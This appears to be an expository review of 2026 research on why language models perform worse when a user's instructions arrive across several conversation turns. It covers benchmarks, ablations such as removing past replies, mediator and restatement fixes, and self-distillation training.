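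These measures are coarse on tasks marked simply right or wrong. A model that solves a problem in eight of ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does one that solves it in two of ten. A large fall in the success rate can therefore leave aptitude unchanged. The figures do show that the models could often still solve a task in some of their sharded conversations, so they had not lost the ability.

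Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3 kept 64% of its one-message score and DeepSeek-R1 kept 61%, close to the average for all 15 models. Their replies were about a third longer than those of the other models, which gave them more room to make assumptions.

Reducing randomness did not solve the problem either. The temperature setting controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one, which should never happen at zero. When the whole task was given in one message, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In sharded conversations, making the same change for both the model and the simulated user cut it only from 41.0 to 29.7. Rounding errors in the hardware can change a token even at zero. In a conversation, one different word in an early reply can change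 the user's next message and everything after it.

### Early answers

A conversation with Llama 3.1 8B shows how a guess can persist. The user asked for a total calorie count before giving the details, and the model invented four pastries. As the real details arrived, it also updated its invented figures. Its final answer gave the calories for only one kind of muffin instead of the total the user had asked for.

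In the code and maths tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since models may answer early more often on some problems than on others. But the length of the answers also suggests that models keep adding to old attempts. Answers in sharded conversations grew longer with each attempt, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single message. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer.

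Models also neglected the middle of the conversation, much as they neglect the middle of a long text. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at every turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to the newest documents, while documents from the second and third turns each received only 8%.

### Newer models

In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, reported a similar experiment with five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still did worse when the instructions arrived gradually:

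| Model | Points lost out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

The two newest models lost the least, but their losses were still large. Grok had the highest score when given everything in one message but lost more than Luna, so a high single-message score did not guarantee a small drop in conversation. GPT-4o, the only model in both studies, lost about 28 points on average across the six tasks in Laban's results, compared with 19 here, so the experimental set-up also affects the size of the drop.

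Real users also change their minds. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, simulated three kinds of change. A user looking for a restaurant in New York might reveal that she is vegan, revise the location to Brooklyn, or switch from finding a restaurant to booking a table. Each conversation ended with the user wanting exactly what the original single message had asked for, so the researchers could mark the last answer with the original test. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-5.5 when each kind of change occurred twice:

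| Changes during the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (everything in one message) | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| New details | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Revised details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Switches of task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three kinds | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

GPT-5.5 scored only 3 points lower in maths when details were revealed gradually, a much smaller drop than earlier models had shown, although these conversations had just three turns. In web research, the same kind of change lowered the score by 19 points. The samples were small, with 200 maths problems, 100 tasks each for databases and research, and 50 for software repair, so differences of a few points are weak evidence of a real effect.

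Of the three, task switches hurt performance the most in maths and database queries, partly because models lost track of what the user currently wanted. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current request during maths conversations, it was right 98% of the time after two new details but only 82% after two switches.

A chatbot that searches for documents before it answers can also go wrong during the search. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions into clues and simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. Each question required combining facts from several documents. The quality of the answers fell by an average of 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one, compared with asking the whole question at once. The gap between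 repeated runs grew by 47%.

Some of the loss came from the search, which retrieved worse documents when a question was reworded as conversational clues. In other cases the search found the right documents, but the model failed to combine them. Handa and Azad scored a model's best answer from any point in a conversation, so their figures don't show when a model gave the right answer and later abandoned it.

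### Three requests in a row

*ToolTurns*, published in November 2026, tests conversations that continue after the first answer. The simulated user begins with a vague request, such as asking when a big game is coming up, and reveals the sport, team and month if the chatbot asks. The user then makes two follow-up requests that build on the conversation. The best of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.8, fulfilled 69.6% of the individual requests but completed all three in 39.8% of the conversations.

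Most of that difference comes from requiring all three requests to succeed. If each request had an independent 69.6% chance of success, a model would complete all three in $0.696^3$, or about 34%, of conversations. The actual figure is higher, so successes tended to occur together. Some problems may be easier throughout, or a model that finds the right program for the first request may keep using it.

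More relevant to coherence is that all nine models scored lower on both follow-ups than on the first request. These are the success rates for four of them:

| Model | First request | First follow-up | Second follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6% | 55.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

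The marking method may explain part of the decline. A language model judged each answer using only the program results from the current request. If a chatbot correctly reused a fact it had looked up earlier, the judge couldn't see where it came from and might have marked the answer wrong. *ToolTurns* also has no version with all the requests in one message, so it can't separate the effect of conversation from the difficulty of the follow-ups.

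### Removing the chatbot's own replies

If early guesses mislead a model, removing its past replies should help. Li and colleagues tested this on 2,973 sharded conversations. They kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. Unlike the 2019 tests, which damaged the history to measure changes in perplexity, this one measured whether the model completed its task.

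The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, recovering only about a seventh of the five models' average loss from receiving the task in pieces. Large losses on some tasks partly offset large gains on others. On tasks marked right or wrong, 303 of 595 failures became successes, while 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Scores for calling other programs rose by 0.223, and scores for writing code fell by 0.133, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is useful even when it needs changes.

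Removing the replies can also make the user's messages harder to understand. If the chatbot asked whether the snowballs melt and the user answered "Yes, 2 every 15 minutes", the answer makes little sense once "Acknowledged" replaces the question. The experiment therefore removed useful information along with bad guesses.

Li and colleagues next replaced one reply at a time. They chose 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than when given the task in a single message, and after each replacement they had the model rewrite all its later replies. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one of the replacements raised the final score. The effect was hard to predict from a reply's position, so a simple rule such as deleting the oldest replies would not reliably remove the harmful ones.

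The 63.7% figure exaggerates the harm done by individual replies. The researchers selected conversations that had gone badly, and a second attempt may succeed by luck. They also made about six attempts per conversation. If each rerun had a 15% chance of improving the score without any edit, six independent reruns would produce at least one improvement in $1-0.85^6$, or 62%, of conversations.

Li and colleagues also reran 40 Qwen3-14B conversations from the same points without changing anything, to separate the effect of the edit from luck. Replacing a reply raised the average score by 0.085 compared with these reruns. It improved the result in 57 cases, worsened it in 35 and made no difference in 127. Individual replies cause some failures, at least in this model, but far fewer than the first figure suggests.

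### The intent-mismatch account

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models fail because they misunderstand what the user wants. They divide the work into two steps. If $C$ is the conversation so far, $I$ a possible intention of the user and $R$ a reply, then

$$P(R\mid C)=\sum_I P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C).$$

The first factor is the probability of the reply once the intention is clear, and the second is the probability the model gives to that intention. Suppose a model solves 95% of fully stated problems but correctly identifies the user's problem only 60% of the time. If a misunderstanding always leads to a wrong answer, the model will succeed in only 57% of conversations.

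In this account, guessing early is a reasonable result of training that rewards helpful answers and penalises evasive ones. The model responds as if the user meant what an average user would mean. If the user then adds a detail without objecting to the guess, the model may treat the guess as approved.

Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because the user has left out information that no model could infer. That is true early in the conversation, when no model could know about the melting snowballs, but it doesn't explain a wrong answer after the user has revealed every shard. By then the conversation contains enough information, since the same models solve most of these problems when they receive the shards as a list.

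They propose a mediator, a second language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the chatbot to answer. The mediator follows rules that another model derives from failed conversations and single-message versions of the same requests. On four tasks, this raised GPT-5.2's average score in sharded conversations from 48.5 to 72.6, compared with about 91 when the user gave everything in one message.

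Reminding a model of the facts helped much less than the mediator did. GPT-4o-mini's sharded score was 53.6. A summary raised it to 54.7, an external memory to 56.5 and the mediator to 73.9. These conversations were short enough to fit in the context window, so it makes sense that storing their facts elsewhere helped little.

One of the mediator's rules was to collect details from the user's messages and ignore the chatbot's replies, and the chatbot received only the result. The mediator may therefore have helped by stating the user's intention more clearly, by removing misleading replies, or by doing both.

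An experiment by Tack and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of unclear intent from that of old context. It kept the conversation history and added a correct statement of what the user wanted at every turn. On database queries with task switches, adding these statements raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, recovering two-thirds of the loss from the 80% it scored with a single message. The remaining third suggests that old context can interfere even when the current request is clear, but it amounts to only five of 100 answers.

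### Restating the request

The simplest repair is to repeat what the user has said. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways on the four tasks with right or wrong answers:

| How the information arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Sharded conversation | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Each message repeats all earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One extra message at the end repeats everything | 66.5 | 76.6 |
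| All shards in one message, with no earlier conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Original message | 86.8 | 93.0 |

The extra message recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss. The message contained essentially the same information as the list of shards, but the model scored 14 points lower than when the list came first. The earlier conversation must have caused most of that difference. This is stronger evidence that the history does harm than the average gain of 0.027 is, because a restated request can be understood without the deleted replies.

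A program can't easily add such a message at the right time, since it doesn't know which of the user's messages will be the last. Repeating everything at every turn avoids this problem but helped GPT-4o much less. Users can do better by asking the chatbot to put together everything they have told it and then pasting the result into a new conversation, as Laban and colleagues suggest.

Omitting past replies without restating the request is riskier, as the losses on code show. Huang and colleagues had found that summaries of a chatbot's replies often worked better than the full replies. A program that deleted only the harmful replies might work even better, but Li and colleagues could identify harmful replies only afterwards, by replacing replies and checking the final score.

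### Training a model on its own answers

Another approach is to train the model to handle instructions that arrive gradually. A model already does well when it receives all the shards in one list. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses a form of self-distillation to train the model to answer at the end of a conversation as it would have answered the list.

The first stage trains the model to wait before answering. Chen and colleagues split school maths problems into shards and built conversations in which the chatbot postpones its answer or asks for a specific missing detail. Each conversation ends with one of the model's own correct answers to the list of shards. Models trained with this stage alone were too reluctant to answer.

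In the second stage, the same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher is the original model with the list of shards. The student, which has some additional trainable parameters, has a sharded conversation that includes its own intermediate replies. Both then process the same final answer, which the teacher has written, and training brings the student's probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's. If the teacher's distribution at token $t$ is $p_t$ and the student's is $q_t$, the loss over an answer of $N$ tokens is

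$$\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,m_t)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,m_t)\right],\qquad m_t=\tfrac12(p_t+q_t).$$

VHRED also used KL divergence, to compare its prior and posterior. Suppose the next token is the number of hours in the snowball problem. The teacher gives "5" a probability of 0.9 and "3" a probability of 0.1, while the student, because of its earlier wrong guess, gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is about 0.28. If training raises the student's probability for "5" to 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.01.

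The table gives accuracy on maths problems that the researchers had not used for training:

| Model | List of shards, before training | Sharded, before training | Sharded, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 |

After training, the models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message performance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first training stage raised accuracy from 44.7 to 55.6, and the second raised it to 71.7. When the second stage used prepared intermediate replies instead of the model's own, accuracy reached only 60.0, so it helped to train the model on the kind of history it would produce itself.

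The ability also transferred to other tasks after brief further training on those tasks' answer formats. On database queries, Phi-4's score in sharded conversations rose from 38.5 to 82.2. However, training lowered the smallest model's accuracy on lists of shards from 60.2 to 52.6. Four methods that required no training, such as telling the model to wait until it had all the information, worked far less well.

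These results are good evidence that small models fail in sharded conversations partly because of behaviors that training can change. Chen and colleagues tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the results do not establish how much training would help larger ones.

A further method uses extra reasoning only when a conversation seems to be going wrong. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, recorded a model's hidden state $h_t$ after each user message. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between the latest change in the state, $v_t=h_t-h_{t-1}$, and the previous change, $v_{t-1}$. A value near 1 means the state keeps moving in the same direction, and a value near −1 means it has reversed. In failed conversations, reversals were more common and the states spread out less over time. Using both signals to decide when to reason raised success on τ-Bench,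 a test of customer-service tasks, from 24.1% to 39.6% and reduced token use by 11.2%. The method requires access to hidden states, which companies that offer models only as an online service do not usually provide.

### Simulated and real users

All these experiments used programs to simulate the users. This lets researchers repeat a conversation thousands of times, but simulated users may behave differently from people in ways that change the results.

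Laban and colleagues think their test probably underestimates the problem. Their simulated user always states the aim first, eventually supplies every necessary detail and never gives up. Real users may misunderstand a term, leave out something essential or want something impossible. But few people would reveal a short maths problem in five messages. In an earlier experiment that Laban and colleagues cite, people who had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat revealed all of it about 34% of the time, and for such users there may be no gap to measure.

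People can also correct the chatbot. If it says that Jay needs 3 hours, a person who knows about the melting may object at once, but the simulated user moves on to the next shard. Liu and colleagues criticise the test because this passive user lets a wrong assumption go uncorrected. In a small additional test, Chen and colleagues had the simulated user state false values and correct them later. Their trained Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as it did with a fully cooperative user.

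The quality of the simulated messages matters too. Laban and colleagues read 200 conversations and found that simulation errors had disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2% of them. *ToolTurns* gives its simulated user more freedom, and a checking program found faults in 42.7% of 1,272 sampled messages, including repetition and disregard for the conversation, problems the tested chatbots also have. A second program rewrote nearly all the faulty messages, and people preferred the new version in 76 of 120 comparisons.
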